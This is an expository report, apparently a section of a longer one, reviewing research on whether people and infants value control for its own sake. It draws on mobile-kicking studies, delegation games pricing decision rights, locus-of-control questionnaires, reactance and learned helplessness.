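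The glances suggest that the babies cared whether their kicks worked. If the babies had kicked without ever glancing at the mobile, the kicking would look much like a habit. But they may have wanted to know what their kicks did without valuing control for its own sake. Yiu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Sloan and colleagues, in which babies alternated between kicking and lying still. Lying still gives up some movement of the mobile, but a baby needs the comparison to estimate its control, whether or not it wants control.

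John Watson reported in 1972 that babies smiled and cooed when their actions consistently moved a mobile, but not when the mobile moved independently of what they did. This is closer to evidence of enjoyment. However, babies can predict a movement they cause better than one that comes at random, so they may have been enjoying the predictability. The yoked experiments on rats have the same weakness. None of these babies could choose between a mobile they controlled and one that moved just as much by itself.

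The simulated babies in Xu and Triesch's model get no reward when the mobile moves. Each limb has a score for its influence on the mobile, and the score sets the chance of moving that limb:

chance of moving a limb = 1 / (1 + e^(average score − that limb's score))

Suppose the right leg has a score of 2 and the other three limbs have 0.2 each. The average is 0.65, so the right leg moves 79% of the time and each of the others 39%.

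This rule for choosing actions has much the same effect as a drive for control. A baby with a different rule could calculate the same scores and lie still, because the scores alone don't require it to move. The model shows that babies can learn about a moving mobile without liking it, but not that they would keep kicking if they had no interest in influencing it.

Babies often kick harder for a while after someone disconnects the ribbon, which some researchers see as an attempt to regain control. Xu and Triesch explain this burst as a response to surprise. In their model, a limb temporarily becomes more active when its kick suddenly fails. They cite a study of babies aged three to four and a half months, in which only those whose brain activity showed a violated expectation had a pronounced burst. Adults similarly flick a light switch several times after the bulb fails, and few of them do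 so out of a desire for control itself. The model's match with the babies' kicking is weaker evidence, since Xu and Triesch adjusted the strength of surprise to fit the data.

Xu and Triesch's most useful suggestion is an experiment that nobody seems to have done. In it, a mobile moves by itself and stops whenever the baby kicks with one particular leg. A baby that likes to see the mobile move should use that leg less. Their model predicts that the baby will use it more, because stopping the mobile is also an effect. If real babies used that leg more, it would be hard to argue that they kick only to see the mobile move, although they could still be kicking out of curiosity.

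### Star machines for work and play

Yiu and colleagues also tested older children and adults. They wanted to know whether people look for empowerment, or influence over what they later observe. In their first experiment, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three imaginary machines turn out stars. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot:

- One machine made a star to match the slot, so the large slot gave a large star.
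- One always made the same size of star, whichever slot received the object.
- One made stars of random sizes.

Yiu and colleagues call the machine that always made the same size "controllable" because its results were reliable. But by the contingency formula, it gave people no control over size, since every slot led to the same result. Only the matching machine let people decide how large a star would be.

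People understood the difference reasonably well. When the researchers added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star, 81% of adults and 46% of children used the right slot on the matching machine, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three machines. This task and most of the others in the study test the estimate of control.

The researchers then asked people which machine they would keep. When the purpose was to "work to make new things", 75% of adults and 49% of children picked the matching machine. But a machine that does what its user wants is better for work, so they were pursuing control instrumentally. The second experiment has the same limitation. The researchers asked people to pick a machine for making things bigger or brighter, and most picked the one that let them control the relevant feature.

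The question about play is more revealing, because people had no particular result to achieve. Most adults (59%) still chose the matching machine, but children split almost evenly across the three machines, with 31% choosing the matching one. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work.

The children showed no clear preference when they were free to play, which is when a strong drive for control should have appeared. They may have enjoyed surprises as much as control, or some may not have understood the machines well enough to care which one they kept. The adults' answers fit a drive for control better, but they may also reflect a view of play as making things. Nobody had to give anything up, so the experiment can't show how much the preference mattered to them.

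### When choosing has less effect

A drive for control should depend on the estimate of control. In the earlier formula for the incentive to act, the extra value of being in control counts for less when acting is expected to make less difference. But someone who likes making decisions for their own sake would enjoy a decision just as much if it had no effect.

The third experiment in the 2023 study tested this with the same 36 people as the second. The computer sometimes swapped the picture a person had selected for the other one, after both free and forced choices. Every picture gave a reward 75% of the time, so people never had control over the reward, only over which picture they ended up with.

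| Swaps | P(left picture given left key) | P(left picture given right key) | Control over the picture | People picked the free option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | about 67% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | about 64% |

The overall fall was not statistically significant. But as swaps became more common, people switched back to the free option less often after a forced trial. They were still as likely as before to pick it again after a free trial. Losing some control seems to have made people less keen to return to choosing, but it doesn't seem to have made them give it up.

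This is modest evidence that people's estimate of their control limits their drive for it. People always began with the block that had no swaps, so boredom could have contributed to the change. They also kept a good deal of control over the picture in the last block. With 50% swaps, both keys would lead to each picture equally often, so people would have no control. If they knew that their choice had no effect and still preferred the free option, that would show that they like making decisions rather than having influence.

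Some participants may not have known how little their choices affected the results. When there was no swap, they tended to repeat a choice that had just paid and abandon one that hadn't, as though some pictures paid better than others. After a swap, they usually repeated their original choice whatever the result. The researchers think participants were trying to hold on to control. But the result of a swapped trial came from a picture the person hadn't chosen, so participants may have ignored it for that reason.

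Mistry and Liljeholm found a clearer link between how much a choice affects the outcome and how much people want to make it. Suppose two buttons give out red and green tokens of equal value. In one room, both buttons give red 70% of the time. In another, one button gives red 70% of the time and the other 30%. Every button is equally unpredictable, but the choice of button affects the colour only in the second room. People preferred situations like the second room. Ly and colleagues summarise the research as showing that people preferred free choice more strongly when the choice had more effect on the outcome.

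The preference need not come from an innate drive, because people could have learned long before the experiment that it is useful to be able to get either colour in case they later want one more than the other. But the preference does depend on the estimate of control, since a person who couldn't tell the two rooms apart would have no reason to prefer one.

How much control people think they have can also affect how good a win feels. Stolz, Müller-Pinzler and colleagues (2020), in *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics*, gave people three ways to win 20 cents. They could start an automatic gamble, guess which of two colours would win, or try to find the brightest square in a grid. The researchers fixed the results in advance, and everyone won half the time. People still felt somewhat more in control when guessing a colour than when starting the gamble,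 and much more when looking for the brightest square. Winning made them prouder in the tasks where they felt more in control, and the effect on pride was larger than the effect on happiness.

In a later experiment, Stolz and colleagues let people choose between guessing a colour and finding the brightest square, and varied how much money each option offered. People's pride in their successes predicted how strongly they preferred the task with more apparent control, even when it paid less. They may also have wanted to test their eyesight or expected to win more often at a task of skill, so their preference can't be attributed purely to wanting control. Even so, pride requires people to believe that they caused the result, and people who are equally sure of that can differ in how proud they feel.

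## Economic games that put a price on deciding for oneself

Economists have designed games in which players can keep a decision or hand it to another person, who has their own interest in the result. The games measure how much money players give up to keep the decision, so they come closer than the choice tests to measuring resistance to others' control.

### The delegation game

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz had people play a game in pairs. One player, the principal, starts with the right to make a decision and can keep it or hand it to the other player, the agent. Whoever then holds the right picks one of two risky projects and chooses how much effort to put into it, from 0 to 100. That number is the project's percentage chance of success, and the cost of the effort comes out of the decision-maker's earnings.

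Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the game in France and Japan. One version had these payoffs, in points, before the cost of effort:

| Result | Principal gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's preferred project succeeds | 220 | 190 |
| The agent's preferred project succeeds | 190 | 220 |
| The project fails | 100 | 100 |

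The cost is the effort squared, divided by 100, so an effort of 60 costs 36 points.

Both players choose a project and an effort before they know whose choice will count. The principal also names the minimum effort the agent must choose for the principal to hand over the decision. The agent's choice counts if their effort reaches that minimum, and otherwise the principal's does.

The minimum shows where the principal is indifferent between deciding and delegating. Agents choose their effort without seeing the minimum, so setting it too high can't make them try harder. It only makes the principal keep some decisions they would rather delegate, and a minimum that is too low does the reverse. The principal's guess about the agent's effort doesn't change which minimum is best, because the minimum applies to the effort the agent chose.

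Consider a principal who cares only about average earnings. Their best effort is 60, which leaves them with 184 points if the project succeeds and 64 if it fails:

keeping the decision: 0.6 × 184 + 0.4 × 64 = 136

An agent who puts in an effort of 40 would earn the principal the same amount, because the agent pays for the effort:

delegating at 40: 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136

This principal should therefore name a minimum of 40. Suppose they name 70 instead, where delegating would earn them 0.7 × 190 + 0.3 × 100 = 163 points. If they are indifferent between 136 points with the right to decide and 163 points without it, the right itself must be worth 27 points to them.

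People may dislike risk or care about what the other player earns, so average earnings are not enough. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers turn each principal's choices into two lotteries. The control lottery gives both players the same chances and payoffs as keeping the decision, and the delegation lottery gives them the same chances and payoffs as handing it over at the named minimum. Principals then state the smallest sure amount they would accept in place of each lottery, without knowing that the lotteries come from their own earlier choices.

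value of the right = sure amount for delegation lottery − sure amount for control lottery

The lotteries reproduce the game's money and risk, but not the right to decide. If only money and risk mattered, someone who was indifferent between keeping and delegating the decision in the game would value the two lotteries equally. If they value the delegation lottery more, something besides money and risk must have made keeping the decision as attractive as delegating it.

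Among the Swiss participants in the original experiment, the difference averaged 27 points. Ferreira and colleagues analysed 274 principals and found averages between 19 and 42 points, depending on the country and the kind of agent. The delegation lotteries were worth 13% to 25% more than the control lotteries, and 89% of principals valued the delegation lotteries more on average. These sums are small, since 42 points was about one euro in France, but most people were willing to give something up to decide for themselves.

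According to Neri and Rommeswinkel, the premium in the Swiss experiment was larger when more money was at stake and when the principal's and agent's interests were more closely aligned. The second result would be odd if principals were mainly protecting themselves from the agent, since an agent who wants the same thing is less of a threat.

A rule of thumb could also produce a premium. A principal might refuse to delegate to anyone who would try less hard than they would. In the example, that principal would name a minimum of 60, and the researchers would record a premium of 18 points even if the principal placed no value on the right to decide. Bartling and colleagues argue that limited reasoning doesn't explain their result. Still, it would help to know how often principals named their own effort as the minimum.

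### Freedom, power and interference

Neri and Rommeswinkel separate the possible motives for keeping a decision by asking whose preferences determine whose outcome. People have freedom if their preferences determine their own outcome, and power if their preferences determine another person's outcome. They experience interference if another person's preferences determine their outcome.

Each of the three is the average, over all combinations of preference and outcome, of:

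log₂ [P(outcome | preference) / P(outcome)]

Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer card A or card B, and always gets the one they prefer. Knowing their preference doubles the probability of the card they get, from 1/2 to 1, so they have log₂ 2 = 1 bit of freedom. If someone else picks the card without knowing the person's preference, the person has zero bits of freedom and experiences one bit of interference.

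In the experiment, 244 students in Cologne played a card game in pairs. Player 1 bid for the right to pick a card, and the computer drew a random price between 1 and 100 points. If the bid was at least as high as the price, Player 1 paid the price and picked. Otherwise, Player 1 paid nothing and Player 2 picked. Each player could see only which card was better for themselves, so Player 2's pick gave Player 1 the better card half the time.

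If the better card paid 75 and the worse one 25, Player 1 could expect 75 points from picking and 50 from leaving the choice to Player 2. Someone who cared only about average earnings would bid 25. The researchers used separate lottery questions to adjust for dislike of risk, and estimated that people still bid about 10 points too much, or 20% of the 50 points at stake.

They then varied what the right to pick would bring:

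- In some rounds, Player 2 earned the same amount whichever card Player 1 picked, so the right gave Player 1 no power. Bids didn't change significantly.
- For one group of students, winning the auction gave Player 1 a single card that always paid the higher amount. Player 1 had nothing to choose, and winning only prevented Player 2 from choosing. These students overbid by about as much as the others.

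Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people pay to avoid interference. A model based on dislike of interference was the best fit for 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the group. But the 56% comes from the groups in which winning brought both freedom and protection from interference, and there the two explanations fit equally well. The 77% comes from the single-card group, where the analysis included only 22 people.

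The researchers also point out that every version of their game included interference, so they could detect a dislike of it only by comparing auction bids with answers to the lottery questions. Any other difference between the two tasks might have raised the bids. For example, some people may bid too much in auctions.

### Replacing the other person with a computer

Ferreira and colleagues tested for interference by varying the agent in the delegation game. Some principals faced a person. Others faced a computer program that they knew would always pick the agent's preferred project and choose its effort at random. A third group faced the same program, but the agent's earnings went to a person who made no decisions.

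| Who would decide instead | Who else the decision affected | Premium in France | Premium in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | That person | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A computer | A passive person | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| A computer | Nobody | 36.5 | 40.9 |

If people dislike interference, they should pay more to keep a decision from another person than from a computer that decides on a passive person's behalf. Participants paid 1.1 points less in France and 12.1 points less in Japan. If people like power, they should pay more when their decision affects someone else. Participants paid 5.9 points more in France but 9.5 points less in Japan. None of these four differences was significant at the 5% level.

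The premium remained large in both countries when the other decision-maker was a computer and nobody else was affected. The researchers attribute it to self-reliance, which they define as a desire to implement one's own decision. In this report's terms, self-reliance is a drive for control, not resistance to others' control. Further tests suggested that people weren't simply avoiding the computer's randomness.

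The researchers treated self-reliance as whatever remained after they removed the other motives, so it would also include the effect of a rule of thumb. The estimates for the other motives are also imprecise. Only 43 French principals faced a person and 41 faced the computer with a passive person, and the standard errors are too large to rule out a dislike of interference worth about 12 points. The premium was similar in France and Japan when only a computer was involved, but students in both countries could still have learned to value deciding for themselves.

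### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments found that power matters little, but their findings on interference differ. Neri and Rommeswinkel removed people's own choice but kept the other person, while Ferreira and colleagues did the reverse. People still paid too much in both cases. Perhaps wanting to choose for oneself and wanting to avoid interference are each enough to make people overpay.

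The timing of the decision may also matter. In the delegation game, principals choose a project and an effort level before they say whether they would delegate, while players in the card game bid before they know which card is better. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that wanting to carry out a decision one has already made may crowd out any dislike of interference. For example, a driver who has planned a route may be reluctant to give up the wheel to anyone, and may care less about who takes it than a driver with no route in mind.

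Both results may instead reflect something unrelated to control, since each experiment compares behaviour in a complicated game with answers about simpler lotteries. An experimenter could test this by running the single-card auction with a coin toss in place of Player 2, so that winning brings neither a choice nor protection from another person. If people still overbid by as much, neither freedom nor interference would explain the overbidding.

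Other evidence suggests that only some people resist interference, and only in some situations. Most people in Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment wouldn't pay to reduce interference that had no practical effect. *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship* (Lübbecke and Schnedler, 2019) tested whether people reject interference only to change the outcome, and found that 20% of participants rejected it. *On the economic value of decision rights* (Meemann, 2023), a two-stage laboratory experiment, found that people who valued self-determination placed a higher value on decision rights. People who preferred non-interference did so only when they stood to lose money.

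The clearest signs that people resist depending on another person come from experiments on trust. Neri and Rommeswinkel describe work by Bohnet and Zeckhauser in which people demanded better odds before trusting another person than before trusting a random device. Butler and Miller found that this extra demand was larger when the other person could foresee the consequences of their choice. People may demand better odds because they dislike being under someone else's power, or because they dislike the thought of being betrayed. Someone who would be hurt if a friend stole their money, but not if they lost the same amount in the street, does not necessarily object to the friend having power.

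### Overconfidence that looks like a drive

Overconfidence explained part of what people paid to choose a shape. It is an error in estimating one's own chances, but it can look like a drive for control. Suppose a person and their partner each get a different quiz question. The person bets on one of the two answers and wins $20 if it is correct. Their own chance of being correct is 40% and their partner's is 50%, so betting on themselves costs them $2 on average. If they wrongly believe their own chance is 55%, they think that bet gains them $1 on average. An observer who knew only the true chances would conclude that they were paying $2 for control.

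Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, gave people this kind of choice after asking them how likely each answer was to be correct. By those estimates, people would have maximised their expected winnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of what they expected to earn from the bet.

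An earlier version of the study, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the procedure in detail. Participants saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer, before they knew they would be betting. Later, they saw pairs of their own estimates, without the questions, and chose which answer to bet on. Across 813 choices, they bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, when they should have done so 56.3% of the time given their actual beliefs and 50% if those beliefs had been accurate. Overconfidence therefore explained about two thirds of the excess over 50%, leaving about a third to be explained by a preference for betting on themselves.

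The preference also weakened when it cost more in expected winnings. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, people bet on themselves 12 points more often than their beliefs warranted. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, people nearly always picked the likelier answer. Of the 69 people who followed a consistent rule, 18 gave up expected winnings to bet on themselves and 6 did so to bet on their partner. The other 45 never clearly did either, although many of them favoured themselves when the estimates were equal.

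Participants may have been avoiding uncertainty, since people usually know less about a partner's abilities than their own. The researchers gave some participants their partner's own estimate and earlier quiz score, along with the percentage of previous participants who had answered the question correctly. The average premium per person did not fall, but across all choices the excess almost disappeared in this group, mainly because a few people repeatedly bet on their partner against their own estimates.

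Owens and colleagues' method can also make a preference for control look like overconfidence. To encourage honest estimates, researchers often draw a random probability and compare it with the one the person states. If the stated probability is higher, the person wins if their answer is correct. If it is lower, they get a lottery with the drawn probability of winning. Someone who would rather rely on their own answer than on a lottery can make that outcome more likely by overstating their chances.

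*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports that this kind of motive led people to state chances 18% higher than they believed, so someone who believed they had a 50% chance would say 59%. At least 68% of what researchers would normally have called overconfidence was deliberate. Owens and colleagues also used this method, and warn that it may have made them underestimate the control premium.

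The premium in their experiment is not evidence that participants resist control by others, because the partner never makes a decision for the participant and doesn't know that the participant's money depends on the answer. Participants may have enjoyed winning through their own knowledge, much as people in the earlier experiments felt prouder of successes they thought they had caused.

### Machines that would decide instead

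People who refuse to let a machine decide may object to the machine itself, or they may underestimate its ability at the task. Ferreira and colleagues' experiment largely rules out the second explanation for the premium they measured. The program's effort equaled its chance of success, and principals named the lowest chance they would accept, so they did not have to guess its ability.

French principals paid about as much to keep a decision from the computer as from a person. Japanese principals paid 21.6 points more to keep it from the computer when nobody else was affected, which could suggest that they preferred a human decision-maker. But the computer chose its effort at random, so the result may not apply to a capable AI system.

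Competence is harder to separate from control when people have to judge an algorithm for themselves. The published version of Lübbecke and Schnedler's *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly influence the prediction. If they had simply thought the algorithms were bad, a small influence shouldn't have changed their minds. They may have wanted some part in the result, or the ability to correct an obvious mistake, which would be an instrumental reason to want control.

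The delegation game could separate these explanations if a modern AI system, a human expert and a random device each took the role of the agent. Principals would name the lowest success rate at which they would let each one decide. A higher minimum for the AI would indicate resistance to the machine itself, unless principals had reason to expect its mistakes to be worse. The experimenter could then hide the success rates and ask principals to estimate them. If principals named the same minimum for all three but delegated to the AI less often because they underestimated its success rate, they would be misjudging its competence rather than resisting the machine.

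## Questionnaires and reactions to lost control

In the economic games, some people gave up money to decide for themselves and others did not. The two groups may have differed in how much control they wanted, or in how much they thought they had. Psychologists measure each with a separate questionnaire, so they can check whether people who want more control also believe they have more, and which of the two matters more to how people react when they lose control.

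### Believing in control and wanting it

The psychologist Julian Rotter published a locus of control scale in 1966. It measures whether people think that what happens to them depends on their own actions (an internal locus) or on luck and powerful people (an external locus). For each of 29 pairs of statements, people pick the one they agree with more. According to UC San Diego, six of the pairs are there only to disguise the test's purpose. The score is the number of external statements a person picks from the other 23. One pair in *Rotter's Locus of Control Scale* contrasts the view that some of people's unhappiness is due to bad luck with the view that people's misfortunes result from their own mistakes.

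Someone could pick either statement without caring about control. Jerry Burger noticed this gap as a graduate student, and in 1979 he and Harris Cooper published the Desirability of Control scale, on which people rate how well 20 statements describe them. One of the statements, quoted in *To Accept One's Fate or Be Its Master*, is about enjoying control over one's own destiny.

Burger reviews the research on both scales in a chapter of *Perceived Control*, edited by Reich and Infurna (2017). Burger gave the two scales to a large group of students and found a correlation of −0.19. A high score on Rotter's scale means an external locus, so the negative correlation means that students who wanted more control were slightly more likely to think they had it. Three other studies that used the same scales found correlations between −0.29 and 0.08.

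Other measures of how much control people believe they have are more closely related to how much control they want. In *Dimensions of control and their relation to disordered eating behaviours*, Froreich, Vartanian and colleagues (2016) gave several questionnaires to 175 women in the United States. The last column below shows each correlation on a scale where 50 means that belief and desire are unrelated and 100 means that they always go together, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

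| Measure of belief in one's control | Correlation with desire for control | Of 100 people with above-average desire, number with above-average belief |
|---|---|---|
| Rotter's scale, reversed (Burger's students) | 0.19 | 56 |
| Internal locus on a newer scale | 0.37 | 62 |
| Sense of mastery | 0.51 | 67 |
| Positive sense of control | 0.53 | 68 |

Even in the last row, about a third of the people who want control more than average believe in it less than average. Belief in control and desire for it are therefore related but separate, as far as questionnaires can measure them.

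Both questionnaires have flaws, though. One of Rotter's statements is about sometimes not having enough control over the direction of one's life. Whether someone has "enough" depends on how much they want, so their answer mixes belief with desire. People can also tell which answers make them look strong. In another chapter of the same book, Bonnie Strickland describes a 1973 study in which students filled in Rotter's scale as if they were extremely masculine or extremely feminine. Out of 23, they scored an average of 1.78 when answering as extremely masculine and 22.65 when answering as extremely feminine.

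Burger and Cooper's scale combines several motives. One statement, which Froreich and colleagues quote, is about avoiding situations where someone else gives the orders, which is resistance to others' control. Another, quoted in *Machiavellianism and Gift-Giving in Live Video Streaming*, is about enjoying influence over other people, which is closer to a liking for power. People with different motives could therefore get the same total score. The scale's designers grouped the statements into five factors, but in *To Accept One's Fate or Be Its Master* this grouping fitted the answers of American, German and Japanese students only moderately well.

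Despite these flaws, the scale does predict some behaviour. In one experiment that Burger's chapter describes, participants had to give a drop of blood and could either prick their own finger or let the experimenter do it. People with a high desire for control were more likely to prick their own finger, although they may also have expected it to hurt less. In another, people listened to loud noise while looking at a supposedly soothing colour. Choosing the colour reduced discomfort only for people who wanted control.

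### How wanting control affects the estimate

Burger offers two explanations for the correlation between wanting control and believing one has it. People who want control may interpret events so that they feel they have it, or people who usually have control may come to value it. In a 1986 experiment on the first possibility, Burger asked students to guess the results of 30 coin tosses and led all of them to believe they had got 15 right. The correct guesses came mostly early for some students and mostly late for others. The students then estimated how many of the next 100 tosses they would guess correctly.

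| Desire for control | Mostly right at first | Mostly wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| High | 59.9 | 42.4 |
| Low | 50.5 | 47.5 |

The sensible answer is 50. Students with a high desire for control were the most pessimistic group after a bad start. If wanting control simply made people believe they had it, these students should have been optimistic in both columns. Burger suggests that people who want control look harder for signs of whether they have it, and so react more to what the first few results seem to show. On this account, wanting control affects how much people learn from evidence but doesn't determine what they conclude.

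A study by Zuckerman and colleagues supports this. People with a high desire for control were more likely to believe they could control things that people often can control, such as starting and keeping friendships (a correlation of 0.47). They were only slightly more likely to hold unrealistic beliefs about control, such as that anyone who tries can become a world-class scholar (0.18).

### Noise that people could not stop or predict

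Burger and Arkin (1980) tested whether losing control is worse for people who want it more. They played blasts of loud noise to some participants. Those who could neither control nor predict the noise did worse on a memory task and felt more depressed than those who heard none. Those who could either control it or predict it had neither problem.

According to Burger's later summary, the noise harmed both performance and mood more in people with a high desire for control. In Maier and Seligman's 1976 theory, two people with the same expectation should react alike. The noise experiment suggests that their reactions also depend on how much they want control.

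Still, being able to predict the noise protected people just as well as being able to control it, so some people who scored high on desire for control may mainly have wanted to know what was coming. The researchers also couldn't assign people a personality, so other high scorers may have found noise harder to bear in general. If high scorers are no more upset than anyone else by noise they can stop, it must be the lack of control that bothers them.

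If wanting control makes its loss more painful, people who want a lot of it and think they have little should be especially prone to depression. Burger tested this prediction, called the mismatch hypothesis, by giving students questionnaires at the start of an academic year and contacting them again six months later. Students with this combination were no more depressed than the rest, and a one-month study by other researchers also found no effect. However, students who wanted control and thought chance controlled their lives were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts during the six months.

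People with a high desire for control tend to be slightly less depressed. This may be because they cope better, or because depression reduces how much people want control, and a correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence for the hypothesis is stronger in specific situations. Dental patients who want control over their treatment but feel they have none are more afraid and report more pain. In one experiment, root canal patients with this combination felt less pain when researchers told them to concentrate on the physical sensations. The instruction gave them no control over the procedure, so it may have worked by giving them a way to manage the pain or something else to think about.

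### Reactance

People who lose control sometimes fight to get it back. Reactance, a term that Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, is the motive to restore a freedom that something has threatened or removed. *When Visual Communication Backfires* presents the theory as a sequence of four steps:

freedom → threat → reactance → attempt to restore the freedom

Suppose an employee is used to choosing when to take lunch, and a new manager fixes it at noon. The employee may argue, slip out at one o'clock anyway, or find one o'clock more appealing than before.

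Reactance is close to resistance to others' control, but according to the theory, anything that makes a freedom harder to exercise can provoke it, not just another person. Because reactance occurs only in response to a threat, a person could be highly prone to it and show no sign of it while nothing interferes with their freedom.

It isn't clear that reactance is a separate motive. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* notes that Brehm thought researchers could only infer it from its effects. Later researchers tried to measure it through angry feelings and counterarguments. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) points out that this led some to question whether such measures captured a motive at all. A smoker who argues with a stern health warning may feel that a freedom is under threat, or may just think the warning is wrong.

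Schumpe and Leander also cite evidence that age restrictions make video games more appealing to the children they are meant to protect. Reactance could explain this, but children can also infer from an age label that a game is probably violent or exciting.

*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes reactance theory as assuming an innate desire for autonomy. The assumption may be right, but experiments on adults who resist a warning or a ban don't establish it, because the resistance could be learned. An employee who objects to a fixed lunch hour, for example, could have learned from years of work that managers who fix lunch hours soon fix other things too.

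### Effort first, then passivity

In 1975, Camille Wortman and Brehm proposed that people who lose control first try harder and then give up. Their model combines two theories that appear to contradict each other: reactance, which predicts the extra effort, and helplessness, which predicts giving up. The model's two main quantities are how much control a person expects to have and how important the outcome is. While people still expect control, losing it makes them angry and they try harder. After enough failures, they stop expecting control and become passive.

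A person's effort rises above its normal level over the first few failures, peaks, and then falls below that level. The peak is higher if the outcome matters more. A person who never expected control puts in less effort from the first failures on.

For example, a tenant's heating might break in January. The landlord has always answered the phone before, so when nobody picks up, the tenant calls again, leaves an angry message and goes to the office. After two weeks without a reply, the tenant puts on a second jumper and stops calling. If a neighbour then mentioned that the landlord replies to text messages, the tenant would probably send one immediately. But an observer who saw only the day the calls stopped might conclude that the tenant no longer minded the cold.

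The earlier formula for the incentive to act shows why the model needs a motive as well as an estimate. In that formula, D is how much a person expects acting to raise the chance of success, V is the value of success and E is the effort. If failures only lower D, the incentive can only fall. To produce a climb, we can add a term R for the extra motivation that reactance provides:

incentive to act = D × (V + R) − E

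Suppose V is 10 and E is 2, and that the first failure raises R from 0 to 5, where it stays.

| Failures | D | Incentive without reactance | Incentive with reactance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.5 |

With reactance, the incentive rises after one failure and is negative after four. R is 5 both times, so only the estimate of control has changed, and the person wants to regain control just as much when they give up as when they are trying hardest. The formula is simplified and leaves out Wortman and Brehm's prediction that people end up more helpless when the outcome is more important.

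Trying harder is not enough to show that R exists. Someone who can't open a jar grips it more tightly because a tighter grip might work. Anger is a better sign, though people also get angry when they only want what's in the jar.

Schumpe and Leander describe a later theory of Brehm's, which similarly predicts that reactance is weakest when restoring the freedom is very easy or impossible, and strongest in between. This would explain why people object more to a restriction just before it takes effect than afterwards, when they can do less about it.

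### One unsolvable problem or four

Mikulincer (1988), in *Reactance and Helplessness Following Exposure to Unsolvable Problems*, tested the model on undergraduates. The students first filled out a questionnaire that measured whether they usually blamed themselves or outside causes for bad events. They were then given zero, one or four unsolvable problems, followed by a different mental task.

| Unsolvable problems | Students who blamed themselves, compared with those who blamed outside causes |
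|---|---|
| One | More frustrated and hostile, and performed better |
| Four | Felt more incompetent, and performed worse |

Wortman and Brehm's model can explain this reversal. People who blame themselves for a failure presumably think the result depended on them, so they expect to succeed by doing better next time. One failure challenges that expectation and they fight back, but four failures suggest they lack the ability, so they stop expecting to succeed. People who blame a bad question or an unfair experimenter have less reason for either reaction. In Mancinelli and colleagues' vehicle task, too, people with an internal locus learned faster from failure.

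However, Mikulincer's questionnaire measured what people believed about the causes of bad events, not how much they wanted control. Changes in these beliefs alone could explain the performance results. After one failure, a student may think "I didn't concentrate" and concentrate harder, but after four, the student may think "I can't do these". The hostility fits reactance better, but it could also be ordinary frustration at not finding the answer. A stronger test would also give the students Burger and Cooper's scale. If R is real, performance after one failure should improve most among the students who want control most.

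Other evidence for the curve is mixed. Greenaway, Storrs and colleagues (2014) cite a 1975 experiment by Roth and Kubal in which a brief loss of control made people persist longer on difficult puzzles, while repeated loss made them helpless. Hiroto and Seligman's switch from three to four unsolvable problems also fits this pattern. But *Personal control in organizations*, a thesis, applied the model to work tasks with different amounts of helplessness training and found that its predictions about individual reactions failed. The results fitted the original helplessness theory better.

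### Whether the wish survives

Helplessness researchers often assumed that people who lose their belief in control also lose their desire for it, and that each loss makes the other worse. In *Changing the World and Changing the Self* (1982), Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder argued instead that people rarely stop wanting control, but look for it in another form. When people can't change their circumstances, they adjust themselves to fit them, which Rothbaum and colleagues call secondary control. For example, a student who decides they are hopeless at maths can at least predict their results and avoid disappointment.

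This makes it risky to infer from passivity that someone no longer wants control. But it also makes the theory hard to test, because if fighting back and giving in both count as seeking control, almost nothing a person does could show that they have stopped wanting it. Rothbaum and colleagues also say that anger and protest typically come before passivity, as in Wortman and Brehm's model, but admit the evidence for this order is "far from clear-cut".

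The best evidence that people's desire for control can change is an eight-year study of adults by Brandtstädter and Rothermund, which Burger describes. As people aged and lost control over some of their goals, such as staying healthy, they tended to care less about reaching those goals. Those who narrowed the gap between the control they wanted and the control they had were less depressed. But the researchers measured the importance of particular goals, so people may have kept a general desire for control and directed it elsewhere. The study also followed people over eight years of ageing, so it is weak evidence about whether an hour of unsolvable problems makes anyone want control less.

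### Mixed results in people

The model also depends on uncontrollable events making people helpless, which experiments on people have not consistently shown. Hejka (1994), in *The Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Task Complexity on Learned Helplessness*, reviews the problems. The effects are often small. In one comparison from Hiroto and Seligman's study, people with control took an average of 7.3 seconds to respond and people without it took 8. Many experiments also use unsolvable problems, so participants experience failure as well as lack of control, and either could explain their discouragement.

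In Hejka's own experiments, the result sometimes depended on how loud the noise was. When the first task was complex, only loud uncontrollable noise made people slower to escape a quiet sound later. When the later sound was loud, earlier uncontrollable noise improved their performance. People have more reason to stop a louder sound, which could outweigh a lower estimate of control. That doesn't easily explain why they did better than people with no such experience, though something like reactance might. Hejka suspected that the yoking procedure was partly responsible, because people who heard loud sounds also had more exposure to uncontrollable outcomes.

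Researchers also disagree about whether people have to notice their lack of control to become helpless. Silver, Wortman and Klos (1982), in *Cognitions, affect, and behavior following uncontrollable outcomes*, responded to articles arguing that people do not have to. More recently, Teodorescu and Erev found in *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* that how often people received rewards mattered more than whether they had control. People may stop trying because their efforts are rarely rewarded, without forming any view about control.

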